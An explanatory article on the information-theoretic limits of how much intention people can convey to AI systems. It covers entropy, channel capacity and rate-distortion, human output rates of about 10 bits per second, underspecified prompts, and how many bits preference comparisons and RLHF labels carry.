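# Information-theoretic limits on how much intention humans can convey to AI

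## What it means to count the bits in an intention

Information theory measures how much information a signal can carry to a receiver. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. People send signals to an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they write instructions, pick the better of two answers, demonstrate a task or correct a mistake. Each of these signals carries a finite number of bits. An intention is what a person wants the system to do or bring about, including what the person has not said, and specifying it also takes some number of bits. We can compare the two numbers to judge whether a given means of communication can convey a given intention at all.

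Information theory started with telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took the basic problem to be reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Messages often have meaning, but Shannon treated it as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The sender selects each message from a set of possible messages, and the system has to work for all of them because the designer cannot know in advance which one the sender will pick.

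This narrowness made the theory powerful, but it also calls for care in applying it. Liversidge (1987), writing about Shannon, likened the communications engineer to the driver of a truckload of sealed packing cases, and described how scholars in fields from psychology to landscape gardening rushed to adapt the theory to their own ends. Counting the bits in a human intention is another such extension. It is defensible as long as there is a list of the intentions the person might have and a probability for each. When people have not yet made up their minds, the list is in doubt, and so is any count based on it.

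### A person, a signal and a learner

In this set-up, a person with an intention sends a signal to a learner, here an AI system. The learner starts with a prior, which is the probabilities it gives to possible intentions before the person sends a signal.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human feedback as a chain, U → H → Y, where U is what the person truly wants, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the feedback they give. The learner sees Y and the public context, but never H or U. Information can be lost at either step. A tired reviewer may misjudge what they want, and a reviewer with a clear judgement may have only a thumbs-up button to express it.

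Suppose the owner of an online shop wants an AI assistant to answer customers according to 40 yes-or-no policies, such as whether the shop takes returns after 30 days, ships abroad, or matches a competitor's price. The policies are independent, so knowing one answer doesn't help the assistant guess the others. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets of answers, about 1.1 trillion, and an assistant with no prior knowledge has to treat them all as equally likely. Each answer from the owner rules out half of the remaining sets, so it takes 40 answers, or 40 bits, to convey the intention.

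Shannon counted bits in hardware the same way. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits because together they have 2ᴺ states. *The physics of forgetting* defines the information content of an object as the size of the instructions a friend needs to rebuild it. If the object is either a triangle or a square, and sits either level or rotated, the instructions must specify two binary choices, which takes 2 bits.

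Unlike the policies in this example, a real shop's policies depend on one another and are not equally likely to be yes or no, so an assistant that already knows how shops usually run needs fewer than 40 bits.

### The basic measures

Description length is the number of bits it takes to single something out for a given receiver. If the receiver assigns probability p to an outcome, its description length is −log₂ p. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, works this out for the four-digit code 0010. When every digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the code has probability 1/16, so it carries 4 bits. Likewise, an intention with a prior probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and each of the shop's possible sets of answers, with probability 1/2⁴⁰, takes 40 bits.

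Probability and code length are linked because short codes are scarce. There are only two binary strings of length one and four of length two, so, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out, at most two outcomes can have a 1-bit description and at most four a 2-bit description. A receiver that reserves a short code for one intention has fewer left for the rest. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) restates the standard result that giving an outcome probability P is equivalent to encoding it in −log₂ P bits, up to rounding. A description length is therefore always relative to a particular receiver, and the same intention can take few bits to convey to one learner and many to another.

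Entropy is the average number of bits needed to settle an uncertain question. It is the sum of each outcome's description length multiplied by its probability, or H = −Σ p log₂ p. Shannon's example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 achieves exactly that average. Four equally likely letters would need 2 bits each. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so an assistant with no prior knowledge needs the most bits of instruction.

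Mutual information is the average number of bits one quantity provides about another. It equals the uncertainty before the signal minus the uncertainty that remains after it. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, and 1% of them arrive wrong. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.081 bits per digit. The true rate is therefore 919 bits per second, not the 990 found by subtracting the ten errors. If half the digits arrived wrong, the line would carry no information, even though the receiver would still get 500 digits right each second by chance.

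Suppose the shop owner answers all 40 questions but gets one in a hundred wrong at random. Each answer then carries about 0.92 bits about what the owner wants, and the 40 together carry about 36.8. The missing 3.2 bits correspond to a roughly one-in-three chance that at least one policy is wrong. Shannon also proved that, to correct such errors, an observer who sees both the original and the received message must supply, on average, at least as many bits as the remaining uncertainty, and with good coding need not supply many more.

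Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a means of communication can carry, per use or per second. A noiseless teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol. A sender can convey far less than the capacity allows, and an operator who presses the same key all day transmits no information. Shannon's central theorem is that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, even on a noisy line. If the rate is above capacity, no code can reduce the receiver's uncertainty about the message below the amount by which the rate exceeds capacity.

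The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Shannon proved a form of it in an appendix, and it covers operations that involve chance. If the owner ticks ten boxes on a form, the ticks carry at most 10 bits about the policies. The assistant may reread the form, summarise it or generate a thousand practice dialogues from it, but the owner's contribution stays at 10 bits or less. Anything the assistant knows about shops from elsewhere belongs to its prior. Cao applies the inequality to the chain from wants to judgement to feedback, where the feedback can carry no more information about what the person wants than the weaker of the two links allows. An owner who has decided on 25 policies but has a form with room for only ten delivers at most 10 bits. A longer form can raise that limit to at most 25 bits.

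Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits needed when a stated amount of error is acceptable. Shannon needed it for continuous signals such as sound, because specifying an exact value would take infinitely many digits. For any chosen tolerance, he defined a minimum rate and proved that a channel with at least that capacity can meet the tolerance, while a smaller one cannot. Suppose the shop owner accepts an average of four wrong policies out of 40. For yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers, the theoretical minimum at a 10% error rate is about 0.53 bits per question, or about 21 bits for all 40. Stating 32 policies and letting the assistant guess the other eight would also produce four errors on average, but it takes 32 bits.

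Getting near that figure takes a cleverer scheme, in which the owner and the assistant agree in advance on a long catalogue of complete policy sets and the owner sends the number of the set closest to what they want. A catalogue of around two and a half million entries corresponds to the 21 bits, though with only 40 policies a working catalogue would have to be somewhat longer. Few people would want to instruct an assistant this way, but the minimum is still useful because it holds for every possible scheme.

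### Length, information and effect

How much a message "contains" can mean its length, the number of bits it carries about the intention, or the size of its effect on the learner, and these can differ enormously.

In *The Mathematics of Communication* (1949), which explained Shannon's theory to general readers, the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished the technical problem of transferring symbols accurately, the semantic problem of whether the receiver's interpretation matches the sender's meaning, and the problem of whether the message leads to the desired conduct. He also gave a well-known example of how little a message's length has to do with the information it carries. If a sender must choose between two messages, the King James Bible and the word "Yes", the choice is worth one bit. The number of bits depends on what the sender could have sent, so it cannot be determined from the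 message alone.

Suppose the assistant asks the owner, "Shall we offer free returns?" and the owner replies "Yes." The assistant then rewrites 200 product pages, writes to every past customer and rebuilds the refund process. The three-character reply leads to all of this work, but it carries at most one bit on average about what the owner wants, because it only selects between carrying out the plan and dropping it. The details of the plan came from what the assistant already had.

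A yes-or-no answer conveys less than one bit on average if the assistant can partly predict it. When the assistant gives "Yes" a probability of 90%, the answer conveys 0.47 bits on average. A "Yes" conveys 0.15 bits and a "No" conveys 3.3. A single word can therefore convey more than one bit, but only when it is unlikely, so the average for a yes-or-no reply never exceeds one.

The opposite case is a long message that says little about the matter in hand. Some of the length is built into the language: Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, so that the structure of the language fixes about half of what a person writes. More of it may concern other things. Three messages from the shop owner show how the counts come apart, for an assistant that starts with no prior knowledge:

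| Message | Length | Bits about the 40 policies | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", in reply to the question about free returns | 3 characters | 1 | Hundreds of actions |
| A 400-word letter on why the shop does not ship abroad | About 2,400 characters | 1 | One policy settled |
| A row of 40 letters, each Y or N, in an agreed order | 40 characters | 40 | All policies settled |

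The letter does carry a good deal of information about the owner's reasons and temperament, which may help the assistant with other tasks. A count of bits means little until we specify what the bits are about.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a robot that gives a human free control of a board of two-way switches but blocks every move towards the human's goal. Twenty switches have 2²⁰ settings, so the board can register 20 bits. But the human has only four candidate goals, so even if they used the board to signal their goal, they could reveal at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about it, however many switches were added.

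### The test

Together, these measures give one condition for conveying an intention. The person must deliver at least as many bits about it as the learner still needs to reach the desired accuracy.

Supply is the mutual information between the signal and the intention, given what the learner already knows. Channel capacity sets an upper limit on supply, but neither capacity nor message length measures it. Demand depends on the learner's prior and the tolerance for error. If the learner must get everything right, demand equals the entropy of the intention under the prior, which is 40 bits for the shop. If some errors are acceptable, demand is the rate-distortion minimum instead.

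Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety expresses a similar idea in cybernetics, the study of control and regulation. In one interpretation recorded by the Principia Cybernetica Web, the information available limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform. More information than the selection requires may go to waste, and less makes the decisions arbitrary. If an owner answers only 30 of the 40 questions, all correctly, the assistant has 30 of the 40 bits it needs and must guess the other ten policies, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

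The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the person and the learner may use an adequate channel badly. If the same owner will accept four wrong policies out of 40, demand falls to about 21 bits, well below the 30 supplied. But the assistant will get five of the ten unanswered policies wrong on average, which misses the target. A better scheme could have met the target with the same 30 bits.

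A bit count also leaves open whether the learner understood. Weaver imagined a speaker who asks "Do you now understand me?" and hears "Certainly I do", though the listener may not have understood the question. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) formalizes this problem. Classical rate-distortion theory assumes that sender and receiver share a codebook, and Nixon argues that this assumption fails when they differ in their capacity to process what they observe. In his worked example, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes of past observations, while an agent with one memory state distinguishes 289, so some of what the first agent means depends on distinctions the second does not make. Nixon's experiments use small simulated environments, and he treats applications that do not follow directly from his theorems as qualitative. A simpler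 example also shows why a shared code matters. Suppose the owner sends the row of 40 letters, but the assistant's list has the same questions in a different order, with none in its original place. All 40 bits arrive, but on average 20 of the policies are wrong.

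## How much a person can say, and how much an instruction carries

An AI system can read a book in seconds, so the person is usually the slower end of the channel. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered measurements of human performance from laboratory experiments, paid work and competitive games, and concluded that people produce about 10 bits of information per second. That rate limits how much a person can tell an AI system in a given time. How much of that information conveys the person's intention depends on how they word an instruction and how the system interprets what they leave out.

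### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, including only the differences that matter to the task. For a typist, striking a different key counts as a different action, but striking the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. Without a task, the count would keep growing as movements were measured more finely.

An advanced typist copying a handwritten manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Zheng and Meister put this at 10 bits a second, because English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. If all of a keyboard's dozens of keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry five or six bits. Typists rely on the predictability of English, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. By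 the same calculation, a presenter speaking at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits a second.

Games and memory contests provide a check that does not depend on language. The record for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded is 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent looking at the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits, at nearly 12 bits per second. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a memory champion learned one in 12.74 seconds, at about 18 bits per second.

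| Activity | What the person did | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | Recalled 1,467 digits after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Reacting to lamps | Pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up | About 5 |
| Typing English | Copied 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Moving a hand between targets | Worked at full speed for about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | Took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
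| Memorising a deck of cards | Took in 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Read 28 to 45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Identified what was shown in half a second | 30–50 |

Ten bits per second is therefore a round number for results that range from about 5 to 50. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two. That is precise enough for their argument, because they compare the figure with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

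At least one of their entries also looks wrong. They put the best Tetris players at about 7 bits per second because these players place three or four pieces a second, each in one of at most 36 positions. Choosing among 36 equally likely positions conveys 5.2 bits, so the upper limit should be 16 to 21 bits per second. One gets 7 only by multiplying the number of positions by the pieces per second before taking the logarithm. The corrected value is still within about a factor of two of 10 bits per second.

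A more important qualification here is that nearly all of these people were copying, reacting to or memorising material they were given, whereas a person writing an instruction also has to work out what to ask for. Zheng and Meister's closest example is the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of one item out of perhaps a million (20 bits) within a few seconds. They infer a rate of 10 bits per second or less, but the argument is informal and nobody timed the players. For composing instructions, 10 bits per second is probably a high estimate.

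### Why speech comes out at 39

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found a figure four times as high. They recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud translations of the same 15 short texts, and counted the syllables per second. They then used separate collections of written text to estimate how many bits a syllable carries in each language, which ranged from 4.8 in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese.

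Speakers of languages with less informative syllables talked faster. Multiplying information per syllable by syllables per second gave an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5. The languages varied less in this information rate than in speaking rate.

The gap between 39 and 10 comes mostly from how much context each method takes into account. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard a syllable is to predict from the previous syllable in the same word, ignoring all earlier words. A listener who hears "we do not ship outside the" has a good idea of what is coming, but the measure uses none of those words to predict the next syllable, which raises the calculated rate. They chose this measure partly because some of their sources listed only word frequencies, and they left longer contexts to future work. They also cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds, which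 raises the rate further.

Zheng and Meister argue on these grounds that the true rate of speech is below 39 bits per second. Their figure of 13 bits per second for a presenter accounts for the predictability of whole passages. A language model also predicts each word from everything before it, so 13 is the better guide to how much information speech adds for the model. The figure of 39 is still useful as a cautious upper limit, and the comparison between languages does not depend on which figure is right.

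### Objections to the low figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the question, estimates that describing a person's posture requires about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions and samples them ten times a second. The arithmetic is right, but Paradromics treats every joint as free to take any position at every moment, regardless of the other joints and of where it was a tenth of a second earlier. Real movement is much more predictable. Zheng and Meister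 would also exclude any variation that makes no difference to the task.

Meister accepts that unconscious processing could in principle be much faster. Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that Meister has yet to see anyone demonstrably learn or respond at such a rate.

This dispute matters less for instructions than it might seem, because the 10-bit figure covers deliberate choices, which are what written and spoken instructions consist of. Balancing on two legs may take hundreds of bits per second, but those bits carry almost no information about what the person wants from an AI system. A system that watched someone's face or noticed their hesitations might learn things the person never chose to send, which the figure does not cover.

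A direct connection to the brain might not help either. Elon Musk has described typing as a bandwidth problem that his company Neuralink could solve. Zheng and Meister predict that he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, because they believe the limit is in thinking rather than in the fingers. Their evidence is that blindfolded cube solvers spend about as long studying the cube beforehand as they do turning it. If the hands were the limit, the turning should take much longer. This evidence is indirect, but existing implants do not contradict it. One that decodes imagined handwriting reaches 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second.

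### A year of instruction

Someone who spent 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, instructing an AI system at 10 bits per second would send 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes. At the rate Coupé and colleagues report for speech, the total would be about 35 megabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

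Whether 9 megabytes is a lot depends on the intention. The shop owner's 40 policies come to 40 bits, which take four seconds to convey at this rate. The owner's main difficulty is noticing, without a list of the 40 questions, that returns, foreign shipping and price matching each need a decision. Most people notice such things only when a customer asks.

### The bits in a written instruction

To measure the information in a written instruction, we need to know how many bits a character of English carries. In 1951 Shannon estimated this by having people guess a text one letter at a time. The more guesses a letter took, the more information it carried. Zheng and Meister take an estimate of about one bit per character from this work.

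This is lower than Shannon's earlier estimate of about 2.4 bits per character. That estimate treated English as about 50% redundant, which halves the 4.75 bits each character would carry if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. It counted only patterns within stretches of about eight letters, whereas people who guess with a whole passage in view also use its grammar and subject.

A language model also predicts text, by assigning a probability to each possible continuation. The probabilities it assigns to the words that actually occur determine the text's description length. A model that predicts better gives a shorter length, so the figure of one bit per character depends on the reader.

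At about six characters a word, including spaces, a 200-word prompt has 1,200 characters and carries roughly 1,200 bits. A fast typist could copy it in two minutes. AI developers also write long charters that set out how their models should behave, and they use some of these in training. A charter of 20,000 words would have about 120,000 characters and carry about 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. Copying it at 10 bits per second would take three hours and twenty minutes, although drafting it takes far longer. The yearly budget of 72 million bits equals 600 such charters.

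These totals measure everything a reader could not have predicted about the text, and much of that has nothing to do with the intention. The mutual information between a message and an intention is the entropy of the message minus the entropy that would remain if the reader already knew the intention:

I(message; intention) = H(message) − H(message | intention)

The last term is the writer's freedom to say the same thing in different ways. Suppose the owner's 200-word prompt states 12 of the 40 policies. Read literally, it gives 12 bits about them. The owner could have listed the 12 in about 479 million orders, and if all the orders were equally likely, the choice of order would account for nearly 29 bits. Sentence structure and word choice account for many more. No prompt could carry more than 40 bits about the policies, so at least 1,160 of this prompt's 1,200 bits must concern something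 else.

The code length is therefore an upper bound, and the true figure can be far below it. The estimate of one bit per character can also be too high or too low. An assistant that knows it is about to read a shop's instructions can predict them more easily than English in general, whereas a list of product codes is harder to predict.

The owner can give the assistant all the information in a 50-page manual by pasting it into a prompt, which takes a second. This doesn't exceed the limit on how fast people can produce information, because somebody produced the manual earlier, at human speed. If the assistant already has the owner's thousand files, choosing one of them adds at most 10 bits.

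### What a listener can infer from silence

A literal reading gives the assistant 12 policies and leaves 28 open. People rarely read so literally. They ask why the speaker said this instead of something else, and draw conclusions from what the speaker could have mentioned but didn't.

The rational speech act model, from cognitive science, turns this into a calculation. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who rules out only what the words contradict. It then assumes a speaker who favours the words that would best convey the intended meaning to this listener. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears the words and infers what such a speaker probably meant.

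Say the shop ships either to Canada alone or to both Canada and Mexico, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. The owner can write "We ship to Canada", which is true either way, or "We ship to Canada and Mexico", which is true only in the second case. A literal listener who reads the shorter sentence still puts the chance that the shop ships to Mexico at 50%.

An owner who ships only to Canada has to use the short sentence. An owner who ships to both can use either, but the literal listener has a 1/2 chance of getting the right answer from the short one and is certain to get it from the long one. In the simplest version of the model, this speaker chooses in proportion to these probabilities, and so writes the short sentence a third of the time and the long one two-thirds.

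A pragmatic listener who reads "We ship to Canada" therefore compares a probability of 1 under the first intention with 1/3 under the second, and concludes that the shop has a 75% chance of not shipping to Mexico. Averaged over both sentences, this listener gets 0.46 bits about Mexico, while the literal listener gets 0.33. The owner sent the same messages in both cases, so the literal listener missed some of the information in them. If the speaker favours the more informative sentence more strongly, leaving out Mexico is stronger evidence that the shop does not ship there. When the speaker raises the values to the fourth power before comparing them, the listener's confidence rises from 75% to 94%.

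None of this exceeds the limit set by the message's entropy, because leaving something out is also a choice among possible messages. But inferring meaning from silence depends on the speaker having considered the alternatives. If the owner forgot that Mexico exists, their silence carries no information about it, and the listener's 75% is unjustified. Silence can also mean that the speaker considers something too obvious to mention. Someone who asks an assistant to delete old files, without mentioning the only copy of their thesis, isn't giving permission to delete it.

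Even so, taking instructions literally works badly. *AURA* (2026) describes a test on 100 queries written to conceal what the user needs. An agent that took the queries literally scored 0.223 out of 1 for covering the hidden need. An ordinary agent scored 0.733, and one with a separate step for inferring the user's intent scored 0.804. The exact scores may be unreliable because a small, older model (GPT-4o mini) assigned them, but the gap between the literal agent and the other two is wide. The inference step accounted for little of that gap, and in a further test without worked examples its benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

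### Experiments with incomplete prompts

Linguists have long recognised that people leave much unsaid, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes. Researchers call a request with such gaps underspecified, but they define the term differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves it for requests that state the goal clearly but omit facts needed to reach it, as when a patient asks about a drug without mentioning an allergy. The system then lacks information about the world. The experiments below mostly concern requests that leave out part of what the person wants, so the system lacks information about the intention itself.

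In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Automatic checks determined whether the outputs met each requirement. Some checks used a language model, and people agreed with its judgments 95.6% of the time on average.

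Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. Without being asked, the models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, which suggests that developers use many of their words to ask for things the model would have done anyway.

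Yang and colleagues describe the models as guessing these requirements, and a guess of this kind transmits no information about what the developer wants. A model that always opens with a summary does so whether or not the developer wants one. When the developer does want one, the match comes from the model's prior. The 41.1% also depends on the choice of requirements, which Yang and colleagues deliberately made plausible and likely to be shared. A more unusual set would have produced a lower figure.

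As a rough illustration, if the same rate applied to the 28 policies that the shop owner's prompt leaves out, the assistant would reliably get 11 or 12 of them right and be unreliable on the other 16 or 17. The owner would have no easy way to tell which were which.

Which unstated requirements a model guesses correctly also changes with the prompt and the model version. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt contained, the rate at which models met an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the variation for stated ones. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly double the share for stated ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, which would have changed any product that relied on this behavior,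 even if the developer had left the prompt alone.

Models met requirements less reliably when the prompt stated all of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also met many of the non-conflicting ones less often. The longer prompt contained more bits about what the developer wanted, but the models acted on a smaller share of them. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

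One way to look for a model's uncertainty is to run the same request several times and see whether the results differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test of this on programming problems with details removed. On average, the models' programs became less consistent, by a factor of 2.79. But on one set of short Python problems, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks led a model to write ten programs that all behaved identically. All ten followed the same reading of the task, right or wrong, so the repeated runs gave no sign that another reading existed. An owner who asks the assistant about returns ten times and gets the same answer each time has learned what the assistant does by default, but not whether it is what they wanted.

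Some details in a request matter more than others. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines agents that search for sources and write research reports. Removing a single key detail from the request often made the report cover less of what the user needed. The losses were large when the missing detail limited the scope of the question or when a vague phrase replaced a technical term. Leaving out the user's preferences usually made a smaller difference, often too small to be statistically significant. When requests were less detailed, the reports were just as well sourced but answered a somewhat different question, which is harder for the user to spot than an unsupported claim.

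A wrong guess matters more when an agent acts on it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never stated but the agent could discover by looking around. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and the thread contains internal comments about pricing. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the scenarios. This figure doesn't measure success on everyday requests, because the study kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. Another GPT-5.2 model also graded the results. Still, the study shows that strong models can miss a requirement even when they could have found the evidence for it.

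*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers a more hazardous setting, maintaining running computer systems. The benchmark has 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. It varies how clearly the instruction states its purpose, how precisely it identifies the target and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct, safe action the same. Across five set-ups of widely used coding agents, the agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake would do more damage only weakly affected what they did.

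## How many bits a comparison, a demonstration or a correction carries

People can often fill gaps in an instruction by reacting to what the system does. They pick the better of two answers, show how they would do the task themselves, or step in when something goes wrong. Most of these signals are far shorter than a written instruction. To work out how many bits each one carries, we need a model of how a person's reaction depends on what they want.

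### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one model for all of these signals. They represent what the person wants by a reward function, which is a rule that scores possible behaviours. The person chooses from a set of options, and is more likely to choose an option with a higher score:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice)

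The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best. After seeing the choice, the learner gives more probability to the reward functions that would have made it likely.

To apply the formula, the learner needs the set of options the person had. It also has to translate each option into behaviour, because the reward function scores behaviour and not, for example, a button press.

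| Signal | Options the person chose from | What the choice tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The chosen one is probably better |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The one shown is probably better than the rest |
| Correction | Every adjustment the person could have made | The adjusted behaviour is probably better than other adjusted versions |
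| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Stopping now is probably better than carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Behaviour that fits this instruction is probably better |

For instructions, the formula is equivalent to the rational speech act model.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. The robot doesn't know whether the person likes or dislikes three things: walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching a goal. There are eight combinations, which amount to 3 bits if all are equally likely. A comparison between two paths gives 1 bit, because both paths end at the goal and the choice shows only that the person dislikes walking on the rug. A correction to the robot's path also shows that the person dislikes getting the rug dirty, for 2 bits in total, and a full demonstration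 shows all three preferences, for 3 bits. These counts assume that the person makes no mistakes, and they leave out how strongly the person feels about each thing.

Except in a comparison, the learner usually has to guess which options the person was choosing between, and it can guess wrong. If the shop owner stops the assistant because a delivery has arrived, the assistant may conclude that its last reply was bad.

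### A single comparison

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here the scores r_A and r_B already include β. The person picks A 73% of the time if A scores one unit higher than B, and 95% of the time if A scores three units higher. Developers use this model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to predict which output people prefer, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

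A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit. It carries the full bit only if the person never makes a mistake and the learner considers both answers equally likely beforehand. A comparison between options the person values almost equally carries little, because their choice is nearly random. A comparison with an obvious answer also carries little, because the learner could have predicted the result.

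That bit concerns only what differs between the two answers. If the shop owner compares two draft replies that both promise a refund after 30 days, the choice gives no information about the refund policy. The owner may also dislike both drafts. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot show what score is good enough.

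### Estimating the noise

Two people who compare the same answers often disagree, and we can use how often they disagree to estimate how noisy the labels are. OpenAI used comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the people who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

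Suppose every pair has a right answer and two people each find it independently with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives p ≈ 0.84. A label that is wrong 16% of the time leaves about 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the right answer, so it carries at most 0.36 bits.

If the shop owner with 40 policies never made a mistake, she could convey them all with 40 comparisons, each between drafts that differ in a single policy. At 0.36 bits per comparison, she would need at least about 112 to settle the policies reliably.

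Agreement rates reported in 2026 fall both above and below InstructGPT's. People agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, according to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two raters picked the same answer for 110 of 120 queries, or about 92%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases, and in 58.6% of cases where the first preference was only slight.

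| What people judged | Agreement | Chance that each label is right | Bits per label, equally hard pairs | Bits per label, mixed pairs (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive | 56.0% | 67% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Their own slight preferences, again | 58.6% | 71% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| All their own preferences, again | 68.0% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT answers, training raters | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
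| InstructGPT answers, other raters | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Answers about health check-ups | 91.7% | 96% | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The last column allows for pairs of different difficulty. Raters would also agree 72.6% of the time if they always agreed on 45% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. Each label would then carry 1 bit on an easy pair and nothing on a hard one, or 0.45 bits on average. Real pairs probably fall between this all-or-nothing split and equal difficulty. The two rows for repeated judgments are rougher estimates than the others, because those participants could also answer "about the same".

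### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If both raters favour the longer answer regardless of quality, they will agree more often without giving the learner more information about quality, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will also be too high if the learner can already predict some of the labels. If the learner can already pick the better answer 80% of the time, a label that is right 84% of the time adds only about 0.24 bits.

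The assumption that every pair has one right answer is harder to defend, because two careful people can want different things. Suppose InstructGPT's raters made no mistakes and disagreed 27.4% of the time only because their preferences differed. Each label would then carry up to a full bit about what that rater wants, but only about 0.15 bits about what another rater wants. A label can therefore carry three times as much information as the original estimate, or less than half as much, depending on whose intention the system is supposed to learn.

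Some disagreement clearly reflects different preferences. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared each of 400 pairs of replies in conversations about dementia care. They agreed less on close comparisons, and their written reasons showed that they had different priorities. InstructGPT's raters were judging answers to requests that other people had written, so some of their disagreement may have been about what those people meant.

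Asking the same person the same question twice helps to separate the two explanations, because differences between people cannot explain why one person's answers differ. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeated questions when asking people which actions suited a household robot, and gave more weight to participants who answered consistently.

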